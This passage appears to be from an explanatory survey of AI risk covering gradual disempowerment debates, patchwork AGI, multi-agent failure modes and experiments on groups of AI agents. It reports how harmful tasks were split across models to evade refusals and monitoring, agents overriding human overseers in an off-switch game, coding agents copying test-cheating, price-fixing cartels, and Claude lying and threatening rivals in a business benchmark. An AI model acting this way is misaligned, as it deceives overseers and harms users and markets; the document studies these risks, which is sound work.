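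He sees three ways a polycrisis could end in catastrophe. Power could become extremely concentrated, AI systems competing for narrow interests could come to make most important decisions, or an AI could take over. The last possibility connects the two families of threat model. A society is easier to seize if it has already handed its armies and companies to AI, and slower to notice a takeover if crises have exhausted it, so an AI much weaker than Sable might succeed.

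In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He finds that societies in Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's scenarios slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although organised resistance and political conflict have redirected many earlier technologies. People also react to what they expect. A rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers believe it, and Jedlička thinks the expectation of superhuman AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the AI arrives.

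This is a fair criticism of any account that treats the decline as smooth or inevitable. It applies less to Christiano, who expected populist movements for reform but thought they would be badly directed, or to Critch, who described a public campaign to shut down the production web failing because it would mean civil war. Resistance could stop the process early on, but it could also produce the kind of unrest that weakens the state in Bales's model.

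### Why aligned advisers might not be enough

Christiano made the best-known objection to the production web in the comments under Critch's post. He agreed that competition forces companies to produce and invest efficiently, but argued that it doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. If a company's AI served its shareholders, it would hand over the profits when they asked. An aligned AI chief executive would also tell the board where things were heading, and if food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. Christiano therefore considered the companies in the story misaligned in the ordinary sense.

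Critch replied that boards would give up these conversations themselves, because meetings to check the AI's direction slow a company down. The AI warns that without them its decisions will drift from what the board wants, and the board tells it to carry on anyway. Each board wishes the others would stop doing this. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and points out that small shortfalls can compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This is alarming only if the losses accumulate and nobody corrects them. Christiano thought an AI that keeps its board happy from day to day while moving ever further from what the board wants was a standard example of the misalignment that alignment research exists to prevent.

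Part of this is a dispute over words, but the boards' problem is real. Suppose two companies each earn 50 if both keep their meetings and 40 if both drop them, because costly mistakes pile up. If only one drops them, it earns 70 and the other earns 20. Whatever its rival does, a company earns 20 more without the meetings, so both drop them and each earns 40 instead of 50. Even a perfectly honest adviser who showed both boards this calculation would have to tell each that it earns more by dropping the meetings. Foreseeing the result doesn't help the boards unless they can also make a binding agreement to keep the meetings.

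A government could solve the problem by fining any company more than 20 for dropping its meetings. Carl Shulman, who joined the discussion, based his argument on this kind of power. The United States, its allies and China produced a large share of the world's output, already regulated companies over far smaller dangers, and had avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. He thought their leaders would act if they had AI advisers that did not lie to them about approaching extinction. He concluded that reasonably good alignment of each AI with its own user would remove most of the risk.

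Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that competition between two or more cultures would erode their control over technology until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single power. Another participant suggested that leaders might trust AI with military decisions because it was excellent at other things, and find out too late that it was bad at bargaining.

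Shulman's argument is strongest where Critch's story is most extreme. Extinction would threaten the leaders themselves, and they would be likely to notice oxygen running out. But most of the process before that point consists of cheap goods, rising profits and slightly weaker oversight, and no single step threatens a leader's survival. Honest advisers could give a government good reasons to act early, when acting is easiest, but they couldn't instill the fear that has kept nuclear powers careful.

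### Who gets the income?

Tom Davidson, whose growth models appeared earlier, applied a similar test to Kulveit's argument in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. He accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that humans will still own the machines, so if AI systems receive no wages, all income will go to human owners of capital. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from new copies may drive their pay down to what it costs to run them, and governments could tax anything above that. People with money would also still shape culture through what they buy.

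How far wages will fall is also uncertain. Bales draws on economic models in which automation displaces workers but also raises productivity and creates new tasks, as computers created jobs in IT support. If the productivity gains and new tasks were large enough, demand for human work would remain strong, perhaps after a painful period of adjustment. This would be much less likely if AI and robots could do every job more cheaply than people.

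Christiano offered a calculation about whether people who spend money on themselves would lose out to owners who reinvest nearly everything. Suppose the average owner saves 99 per cent of income, one family saves 95 per cent, and the economy grows 10,000-fold. He estimated that the family's share would fall by about half. If wealth grows exponentially at a rate proportional to saving, the fall is smaller still:

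10,000^(95/99) ≈ 6,900

The family's wealth grows about 6,900-fold, and it keeps 69 per cent of its original share. If a family has to spend half its income, its wealth grows only about 105-fold and its share falls by 99 per cent. That family is still much better off in absolute terms, provided that prices for land and food do not rise with everyone else's wealth and that the larger owners respect its property, but a family with no capital has no wealth to grow.

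Ownership therefore protects only some people from Kulveit's scenario. Davidson agrees that states may neglect citizens whose work they no longer need, but he doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power too. If AI is aligned, these leaders can ask it what is coming, and they are few enough to make a deal. He thinks it is about ten times less likely that everyone loses power despite solved alignment than that misaligned AI causes the loss or a few people gain extreme power.

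He also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to respond, and that the middling level of alignment the scenario seems to require may not last. Millions of AI researchers would be working on alignment during the decline. They would either be good enough to make AI steadily more trustworthy or so bad that the danger became an ordinary takeover.

Davidson then tries to make the strongest version of the case he has criticised. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and several geopolitical blocs have their own AI. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the risks, so companies stop selling the truthful kind and come to believe their own marketing. People adopt ideologies that excuse what they are doing anyway, including the idea that AI is humanity's rightful successor. Owners have to use AI that diverts more than 99 per cent of the value it creates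 to its own purposes, because competitors use it too. The blocs cannot agree to stop. To check a rival's AI, a country would have to let its own AI inspect the rival's training data and code, but the rival won't allow that until someone has checked the inspecting AI.

He found this more persuasive than he had expected, but still unlikely. Most of it also assumes AI that serves itself to some degree. Without that assumption, he has to suppose that nearly everyone, including the staff of AI companies, prefers comfortable falsehoods even when their own future is at stake. People do behave this way about some slow problems, but it is harder to believe that nearly everyone would do so at once, for decades, with better information than anyone has ever had.

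### The defenders in 2025 and 2026

Mowshowitz takes almost the opposite view in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expects gradual disempowerment unless something more dramatic goes wrong first, even if every AI is aligned with its user and developer. He thinks people would voluntarily give AI more and more power, and would then be unlikely to survive for long.

In the discussion under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one reader agreed that technical success would not be enough, because nobody knows what to do with it. Another replied that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, would solve the problem. Corrigible AI would rule out the ending in which companies ignore their boards, but it would not make a board use its power to correct the AI. In Critch's scenario, boards stop using that power because they are losing business.

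David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, wrote in April 2026 that he was still not entirely clear on the concept. His *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* collects the explanations he had used or heard. One is that many AI companies plan to automate all human labour. Others draw on the theory of evolution or complaints about capitalism. Another, which he does not fully accept, is the fear that people will forget how to think for themselves. The explanation closest to the original paper is that companies and governments don't care about people for their own sake.

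One of the ten bears directly on alignment. Krueger thinks people will delegate to AI they do not trust if it is skilled enough, even though market forces might seem to favour trustworthy AI. He compares AI to a button that pays a million dollars each time it is pressed, with a 1 per cent chance of destroying the world. A reckless person might be tempted to press it once. If a hundred people each did so, the world's chance of surviving would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Each person keeps the money while everyone shares the danger, so an AI that faithfully serves its user might press the button on request.

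A reader of Krueger's list objected that if AI systems were pressing such buttons, people would call them unsafe and try to take away their power, so it seems odd to respond to human recklessness by keeping humans in charge. Davidson likewise thinks it could be a serious mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is aligned and more competent. This is a problem for anyone who measures disempowerment by counting the decisions people still make. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice, for example, has not lost anything important as long as they can change doctors.

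In his newsletter *Import AI 453*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) drew a more modest lesson from Krueger's list. Even with material abundance and AI that follows their preferences, people could end up worse off if they fail to set up a good system for deploying and directing AI.

### No single system to switch off

In the production web, no particular AI or company has the dangerous goal. If a court dissolved the most aggressive company, its customers would go to the next one. Withdrawing an AI model that many companies used would do more, but those companies could switch to a competitor's. Each of Christiano's influence-seekers, by contrast, has its own goal, so removing enough of them would help.

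Capability starts out spread across many companies and states, none of which could defeat the rest, but it may not stay that way. If Davidson is right about ownership, solved alignment and unchecked competition would most likely produce a small group of very powerful people, an outcome Bales also lists as a catastrophe.

The AI systems need only trade with each other, not act as one, because the same incentives push them all towards faster production. In his exchange with Critch, Christiano doubted that production systems in rival countries would cooperate more closely than this, since a company that freely shared its methods with foreign competitors would lose business. He seems right, and this makes it less likely that the machines would unite against people. Critch's story doesn't require them to unite until the companies defend their factories against everyone else.

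Whether the harm requires misaligned AI depends on the harm. If AI systems obey their owners and tell them the truth, human extinction is hard to explain. Most people's loss of influence is much easier to explain, because an AI can serve a company or government perfectly while it stops needing its workers or citizens.

Many people could notice such a decline, but few could stop it alone, because a company that slows down loses customers and a country that does so may lose companies. Competition authorities, tax offices and legislatures can change the incentives for everyone in their country, most easily while they still have records to audit and the state still needs its voters' work. To change incentives in other countries, they need agreements with other states.

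## Patchwork AGI: general intelligence made of many limited agents

The companies in the production web have AI that can already run a business, but a network might also become powerful while each of its members remains quite limited. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that this range of ability may first appear in a group of agents that have complementary skills, even though no single agent is general. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

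They acknowledge Drexler's AI services as a forerunner but worry most about a combination of agents that nobody planned. Nobody would have built safeguards into it, and people might not notice it for some time.

### One report from four agents

Suppose an investor wants an analysis of a company. Agent A, the orchestrator, receives the request and divides it up. Agent B searches for market news and the company's official filings. Agent C specialises in reading documents and extracts revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D can run code, so it calculates trends from C's figures and B's news. Agent A then turns the results into a report.

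B can find a filing but can't analyse it, and D can calculate but has no data until C supplies the figures. A can't write the report until the others have supplied the material. Only the four together can therefore analyse a company. Mistakes also pass from one agent to the next. If C misreads a loss as a profit, D will calculate a healthy trend from it, and anyone who checks D's code will find nothing wrong.

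The example is weaker evidence that general intelligence can arise from limited parts if the agents needed each other mainly for access to tools and data. That would be the case if all four were instances of one general model, as in many products of 2026, because the model would already have the necessary intelligence. Tomašev and colleagues count access as well as skill, which makes sense for safety because an AI needs both to do damage.

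A network that analyses companies is also far from general. To become general, it would need members that can do nearly everything people do, and a way to get each task to the right member. Tomašev and colleagues think this could happen gradually, as more skills join the network, or suddenly, when someone introduces a better orchestrator. Agents might not need an orchestrator if they could look each other up in a directory and buy the skills they lack. Some members could be human. If the network sets its own objectives and hires people only for narrow jobs, such as physical work, Tomašev and colleagues would still call it patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense.

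Tests of individual models would not detect a patchwork AGI. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can solve, and watching for clusters of agents that keep working together and exchange a lot of information. They concede that there may be no clear moment when patchwork AGI arrives.

### Why specialists might be cheaper

Most jobs do not need the best available model. Suppose the company analysis costs $10 with a leading general model. With the four specialists it costs $3, plus $1 for the messages and checks involved in passing work between them, so the customer saves $6. Over millions of tasks, such savings would pay for a large supply of specialised agents and for software that sends each task to the cheapest agent able to do it.

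The saving disappears if cooperation is expensive. If the four agents needed custom software that raised the cost of exchanging work to $8, the patchwork would cost $11. Common standards reduce that cost. The Model Context Protocol connects AI to tools and data, and Agent2Agent connects agents to each other. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may contribute as much to general ability as improvements in the agents themselves. They expect companies to adopt agents slowly at first, as happened with electricity, because reorganising a business costs money before it pays off. But if connecting agents became almost free, the network could grow faster than its safeguards.

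Digital agents also have some advantages over human staff. They exchange information very quickly, and one coordinator can deal with every agent without layers of managers. Tomašev and colleagues add that copies of one model are less likely to have conflicting aims, at least if their tasks are compatible.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) classifies failures in groups of AI agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

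Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving conventions, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The experiment is small, and the researchers chose conventions that clash. Still, the specialists coordinated much worse than the generalists, which is a difficulty for the patchwork hypothesis because it relies on specialists.

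Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. One benchmark put language models in charge of shared resources, such as the fish in a lake. The best model kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases.

Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017. Where two stations competed, adoption raised profit margins by 28 per cent, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to collude at drivers' expense.

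Hammond and colleagues also describe seven factors that can lead to these failures:

- Information asymmetries: agents that know different things may deceive each other, or miss a good deal because neither can verify what the other claims.
- Network effects: small changes or errors can spread. When an AI model repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles, its accuracy on factual questions about them fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite.
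- Selection pressures: competition can favour agents that bluff or retaliate.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that react to each other can set off feedback loops. Trading algorithms contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make binding promises lose the benefits of cooperation, but agents that can make them can also make binding threats.
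- Emergent agency: a group may have abilities or goals that no member has, as a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could.
- Multi-agent security: groups of agents can mount new kinds of attack, and they offer attackers more targets.

Patchwork AGI would be an extreme case of emergent agency, for which there was very little evidence. Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced their work in February 2025, acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. By August 2026, Anderson, who works at the foundation, could list three prominent safety incidents that involved groups of agents, but none shows that limited agents can together form a general intelligence.

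### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

A safety property is compositional if a group has it whenever every member does. For example, if no agent in a group can reach the internet, the group can't either. Refusing to help with a crime is not compositional, because an attacker can divide the crime among several agents.

Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment that did this with two models. Claude 3 Opus was capable but refused harmful requests, while a version of Llama 2 with its safeguards disabled was weaker but complied with almost any request. The researchers gave the difficult, harmless-looking parts of each task to Claude and the easy, harmful parts to Llama. On requests for code with security holes, each model alone succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, and the two together succeeded 43 per cent of the time. Claude could refuse every request it recognised as harmful and still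 do most of the difficult work.

According to Anderson, the hacking group GTG-1002 has since used this method in a real espionage campaign. The group had Claude split the campaign into innocent-looking subtasks, which other instances of Claude carried out, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the overall campaign. This was misuse, because people supplied the goal. In a patchwork, an orchestrator could divide a harmful task in the same way simply because it divides every task.

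Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, add that bad behaviour by the parts need not produce a bad result overall. They conclude that people have to judge effects at the level of the whole system. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes institutions for economies of AI agents, also points out that checking each agent does not ensure that the system is safe.

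### Correctable alone, uncorrectable together

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that people can be unable to correct a group of agents even when every agent lets people correct it.

They start from an older model with one AI and one human. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. If it is unsure whether its action would do good, waiting is attractive because the human will probably stop a harmful action. The AI counts as corrigible if it likes waiting at least as much as the alternatives. Suppose it expects its action to be worth μ, with a standard deviation of σ, and the human makes more mistakes the larger β is. For normally distributed beliefs, the AI is corrigible exactly when

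|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

When σ and β both equal 1, the AI waits as long as μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. A more confident AI would rely on its own judgment rather than a fallible human's.

Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. Each agent is barely corrigible on its own, since it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching when the other campaign is off. If both campaigns run, the company splits its budget 40/60 between them, and the profit is the average of the two campaigns' profits, weighted by budget share. The numbers in each cell are the profits the first and second agents expect, in that order.

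| | Second agent launches | Second agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| First agent launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| First agent waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

The first agent does better by launching, whether the second launches or waits. If the first launches, the second expects 0.10 from launching and only 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. Both override the manager, although both expect a better result if they both wait. Neither is hostile, and both want the company to make money. But if an agent waits, the manager could run only the other campaign, which that agent thinks is bad.

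Agents remain corrigible, however many there are, when the value of joint action is the sum of the separate values, but a small departure from that sum can undo this. If an agent expects 0.4 from its action and acting together adds a bonus of 0.15, the total is 0.55, and the agent no longer waits when the other acts.

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagined two nations whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each side gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes. If p is the probability that the other side acts, acting is worth 4 − p and waiting is worth 6 − 4p, so acting is better once p exceeds two-thirds. Both systems can therefore end up acting without human approval just because each expects the other to act.

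The formal results assume that the agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and have fixed beliefs that are known to both. Apart from the result about sums, they cover only two agents and a single overseer, who knows the true values but sometimes chooses badly. Communication might let agents agree to wait, or give them new ways to mislead each other. The results also assume that the agents can override the manager. A company can often prevent that by withholding the password that launches a campaign, which seems more dependable than relying on the agents' willingness to wait, but nobody controls all the passwords on an open network.

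*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) offers a more hopeful result. Its design ranks obedience and limits on impact above the agent's task, instead of combining them all into one score. The probability of a safety violation then stays bounded, even for agents that create further agents. This would help a developer whose own agents create more agents, but it would not cover an unrelated agent on the same network. Nayebi also proves that no general method can determine whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever resist correction.

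### Five checkers and a shared blind spot

A group of agents can also make AI safer by checking the same work, as with Drexler's critics. If five checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors, and do so independently, the probability that all five miss a given error is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all five share, perhaps because they run on the same model. Each still misses 10 per cent of errors, so tests of individual checkers show no difference. But all five miss the 5 per cent of errors that fall into the blind spot, so the group's failure rate is about 5 per cent, or 5,000 times as high as before. Adding more checkers of the same kind would barely reduce it.

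Testing the checkers in pairs would reveal the problem. Two of these checkers would both miss about 1 error in 19, compared with 1 in 100 if they were independent. Checkers that can see each other's verdicts may also conform, an effect measured in the experiments in the next section. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to depend on a few underlying models because the best models are expensive to train. Copies of the same model cooperate most easily, but they are likely to share more blind spots than a patchwork of truly different specialists would.

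### A market with rules

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade inside a controlled market, separated from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. They propose four layers of protection: the design of the market, minimum standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation such as liability and insurance. They expect the layers to be robust together only if they fail for largely different reasons, so the five-checker calculation also applies to this plan.

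The market would control what enters and leaves, and people would approve important actions. But agents are valuable because they affect the outside world, and each connection that lets them do so is a possible leak. People may also be unable to keep up with the approvals. At one minute per decision, 100,000 requests a day would occupy more than 200 people for eight hours each.

Prices could discourage harmful behaviour. For example, an agent would pay a high fee for filling a shared database with text that is 95 per cent redundant, because the extra text makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone else. However, safety costs money, so careless agents can undercut careful ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, but admit that it is not always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance.

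To make agents accountable, every agent in the market, including those created by other agents, would have a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner, so investigators could trace its actions to a person or company. Owners can still delete, copy and restart agents, which makes it harder to follow one over time. Knowing who owns the agents also does not settle who is to blame when several cause harm together. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law as a precedent, since it can hold a firm liable as a whole.

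A reputation system would exclude agents that break the rules, and agents would pay a deposit before taking on risky work. If cheating is detected one time in five, a $1,000 deposit deters only cheating worth less than $200. Agents could also use false identities to inflate their reputations. Algorithms like those at the petrol stations can collude without exchanging messages. A good record offers little protection against an agent that behaves well until the stakes are high enough, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

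Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if transactions, resource use or the creation of new tools suddenly increased, much as stock exchanges pause trading in a crash. Agents may learn to stay just below a fixed limit, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend hidden limits that change. Even changing, hidden limits would probably work better against a sudden surge than against a slow accumulation of power.

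The proposal requires an operator who can revoke identities, freeze deposits and halt trade. A company, a government or the patchwork itself could gain these powers by capturing the operator. A more immediate problem is that the rules apply only to agents inside the market, and many agents already work on the open internet. The proposal is most convincing for a bank or government department that can decide which agents to admit.

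### How long would the patchwork last?

Stronger single models may absorb the specialists' work, as Shah and Ngo predicted for Drexler's services. In December 2025, most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours, which Tomašev and colleagues cited as a sign of AI's uneven abilities. If that limit doubles every three and a half months, it would reach 32 hours within a year.

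Falling prices could have the same effect. If all the models in the earlier example become ten times cheaper but passing work between agents still costs $1, the general model costs $1 and the patchwork costs $0.30 plus that $1, or $1.30. Tomašev and colleagues point out that specialists may remain slightly cheaper than general models, but this favors the patchwork only if the difference exceeds the cost of coordinating them.

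Groups of agents do not always accomplish more than separate agents with the same computing budget. Anderson reports that in Anthropic's tests, swarms found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents for the same amount of text processed. Anderson expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where speed matters and agents can use each other's discoveries to decide what to look for.

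The 2025 paper *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* proposes a test of whether better models are enough. On one benchmark of causal reasoning, it reports safety scores of at least 96 per cent for leading models on questions about what they observe, but only 20 to 75 per cent on questions about what would have happened otherwise. The paper predicts that scaling and further training alone will not narrow this gap to within 10 points, and that an external layer for checking and coordination will close most of it. A single model that closed the gap unaided would refute the claim. Even if the prediction holds, it would not show that AGI needs a patchwork of specialists, because the extra layer could coordinate copies of one general model.

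A patchwork of narrow agents therefore looks like a short stage, if it happens at all. Divided access could last much longer, because a more intelligent model does not automatically get a hospital's records or permission to move a bank's money. General agents with different access would still have to cooperate, and the proof about the two advertising agents also holds for intelligent agents.

### Finding the danger in a network

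A group of agents may pursue a dangerous goal that none of its members has. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots that gradually shift the political views of a social network's users, although each bot is programmed only to increase engagement or filter unwanted content. Removing one bot would change little. But if an orchestrator directs the group's work, removing the orchestrator could break up the group, at least until another takes its place.

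Although a patchwork AGI's capabilities are by definition spread across many agents, one company might control them by owning the orchestrator, the directory of agents or the whole market. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose taxing excessive accumulation of computing power and limiting how much any agent or group can control.

The four agents in the example act as one while they write a report, but may never work together again. A cluster that works together for months is much closer to a single agent, especially if its members are copies of one model.

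Even aligned agents can cause harm, because they can faithfully serve owners whose interests conflict. Aligning each agent would still remove many dangers, and Tomašev and colleagues require it of any agent entering the market they propose.

The investor sees only the finished report, and the owner of each agent sees only that agent's part of the work. A market operator with complete records could recognise a dangerous pattern and pause the agents involved, but nobody has those records on the open internet.

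## Experiments on groups of AI agents

Much of the case for worrying about groups of agents rests on theory and a few examples. Researchers have also begun to test in controlled settings whether groups behave like their individual members. Anthropic published one of the broadest sets of these experiments in August 2026. It tested three lines of its own Claude models, in which a higher number means a newer model. Sonnet is the cheapest line and Mythos the most capable, with Opus in between.

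### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic gave 45 agents a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and told them all to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, other agents worked independently, each on a part of the code that Anthropic had chosen. With Mythos Preview, the cooperating agents found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens (word fragments), and the independent agents found 21 while producing 6.5 million tokens.

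The group found 9.9 flaws per million tokens and the independent agents found 3.2. This threefold difference arose partly because the group could search anywhere, while Anthropic had confined the independent agents to core directories. Roughly half of the group's flaws lay outside those directories. In the core code alone, the group found about 133 flaws, or 4.9 per million tokens. The remaining difference could be luck, because a random process that produces 21 flaws in one run could easily produce 32 in another, and 32 would have given the independent agents the same rate of 4.9 per million. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this measure.

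However, the correction is somewhat unfair to the group because the 27 million tokens include those it used outside the core. A cleaner test would give both sides the same code and budget. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, equalised the budget for questions that take several linked steps and found that single agents did as well as groups or better. They suggest this is because a message can lose some of what its sender knew but can't add to it. They expect groups to catch up when a single agent has trouble using all the material it is given.

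The two searches had only 12 flaws in common, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. The group's members had built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. People defending or attacking software would do well to use both methods.

Searching for flaws suits a group because one agent's mistake does little harm to the others' work. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, whose parts have to fit together. Agents proposed changes to the shared code and had to merge them into the main version. In groups of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents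 worked on one another's files and still merged most of their changes, so the most capable model in this test was not the best collaborator. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

### Thirty agents, one name

Copies of one model with the same instructions have little to make them behave differently. When 30 agents started an early version of the game project at the same time, 18 named their working copy of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

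Identical names are harmless, but the same tendency can overwhelm a shared resource. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the queue accepted 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000. Frequent requests can help one agent if the others hold back, but when every agent makes them, almost all of them fail. No agent needed a bad goal for this to happen, and a test of one agent with the queue to itself would not have revealed the problem.

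Anthropic suggests that a forum where agents agree on rules might help, but agents that can communicate don't always make different choices. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive and let them talk to each other, more than half built either a program for rendering images or a compiler.

Agents may act alike because they are copies or because they influence each other. The Copenhagen research group NERDS (2026) describes a naming game that Ariel Flint and colleagues used to isolate the effect of influence. Randomly paired agents each pick a word and receive a reward if their words match. Groups sometimes settled on a word that their members had no preference for, or even disliked, when asked individually. Larger groups were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. A test with ten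 agents may therefore be of little use in predicting how a thousand would behave.

Anthropic did not compare its agents with people in these tests. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) compares the two in a search game where players can copy one another's guesses. Language-model agents copied more than human players did but gained little from it. The correlation between how much an agent copied and how well it scored was only 0.25, compared with 0.87 or more for simple statistical search programs, which copied mainly when it helped. Agents also copy outside the laboratory. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied agents writing on a public wiki and found that they adopted names and phrases roughly in proportion to how often they encountered them.

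Agents can copy rule-breaking too. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School gave coding agents exercises with a faulty automatic test and told them they could report the test but not get around it. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), 94 per cent of agents in one experiment broke the rule after seeing that a peer's shortcut had been accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only legitimate work. Even when a reviewing AI rejected almost every improper solution, 59 of 172 agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11 to 30 per cent over several rounds, although warnings from honest agents limited the spread.

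Vaid planted the first violation in most of these experiments, so they show how cheating spreads but not how often it starts. Still, a developer who tested such an agent alone might see the 4 per cent figure and not suspect the 94 per cent figure. The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than any model in Anthropic's group experiments, identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut.

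### Price fixing

Anthropic also had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each paying the same wholesale price and told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

The agreement is clear evidence of collusion, but the matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers of identical goods also end up with identical prices when they compete hard. Economists expect a cartel to last only if a seller who cheats can expect punishment. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a round at a high price. A seller who undercuts earns 18 once, after which the other retaliates and both earn 6 a round. Cheating thus gains 8 immediately and loses 4 in every later round. If a seller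 values each round's profit at *d* times the profit of the round before, cheating doesn't pay as long as

8 ≤ 4d / (1 − d), or d ≥ 2/3

Patient sellers can therefore sustain the high price, while a seller who cares mostly about immediate profit will cheat. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two patient agents kept prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. This fell to 10 per cent when one of them was impatient, and to 7 per cent when one had less information about its competitor's past prices. Three patient sellers raised prices by 36 per cent, but five raised them by only 3 per cent. Anthropic's identical sellers were therefore unusually well placed to collude, and a market whose sellers have different owners, data and objectives may be more competitive.

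Prices can also stay high without a cartel. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared how its competitor reacted in the two versions. Of nine language-model agents given only instructions and no special training, just one punished the cut. Most of the high prices came from crude rules that ignored the market. A newcomer could undercut such sellers without starting a price war, so the remedy differs from that for an enforced cartel.

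Training can also make an agent collude more. Anderson describes an example from Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals after Anthropic trained it for business tasks and to resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Anthropic's training of the individual model had caused the group behaviour.

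### Facts that only one agent knows

A group should make better decisions than any of its members if each member knows something useful. Psychologists test this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone shares suggest the wrong answer and the facts needed to find the right one are divided among the members.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill, and that a town beyond a tunnel and a city across a bridge both have shelter or supplies. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam is about to release water. Between them, the other two know that a supply truck was on its way to the tunnel and that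 a fire has stopped it. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the driveway up the hill as the best way out.

Across 65 tasks of this kind and 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, groups were right 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent with all the facts. The agents could use a fact once another agent mentioned it, but they rarely asked what the others might know, and larger groups did worse. Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to human groups, which showed the same weakness. Their accuracy after discussion was 38.5 per cent, while people who had all the facts from the start reached 60.4 per cent.

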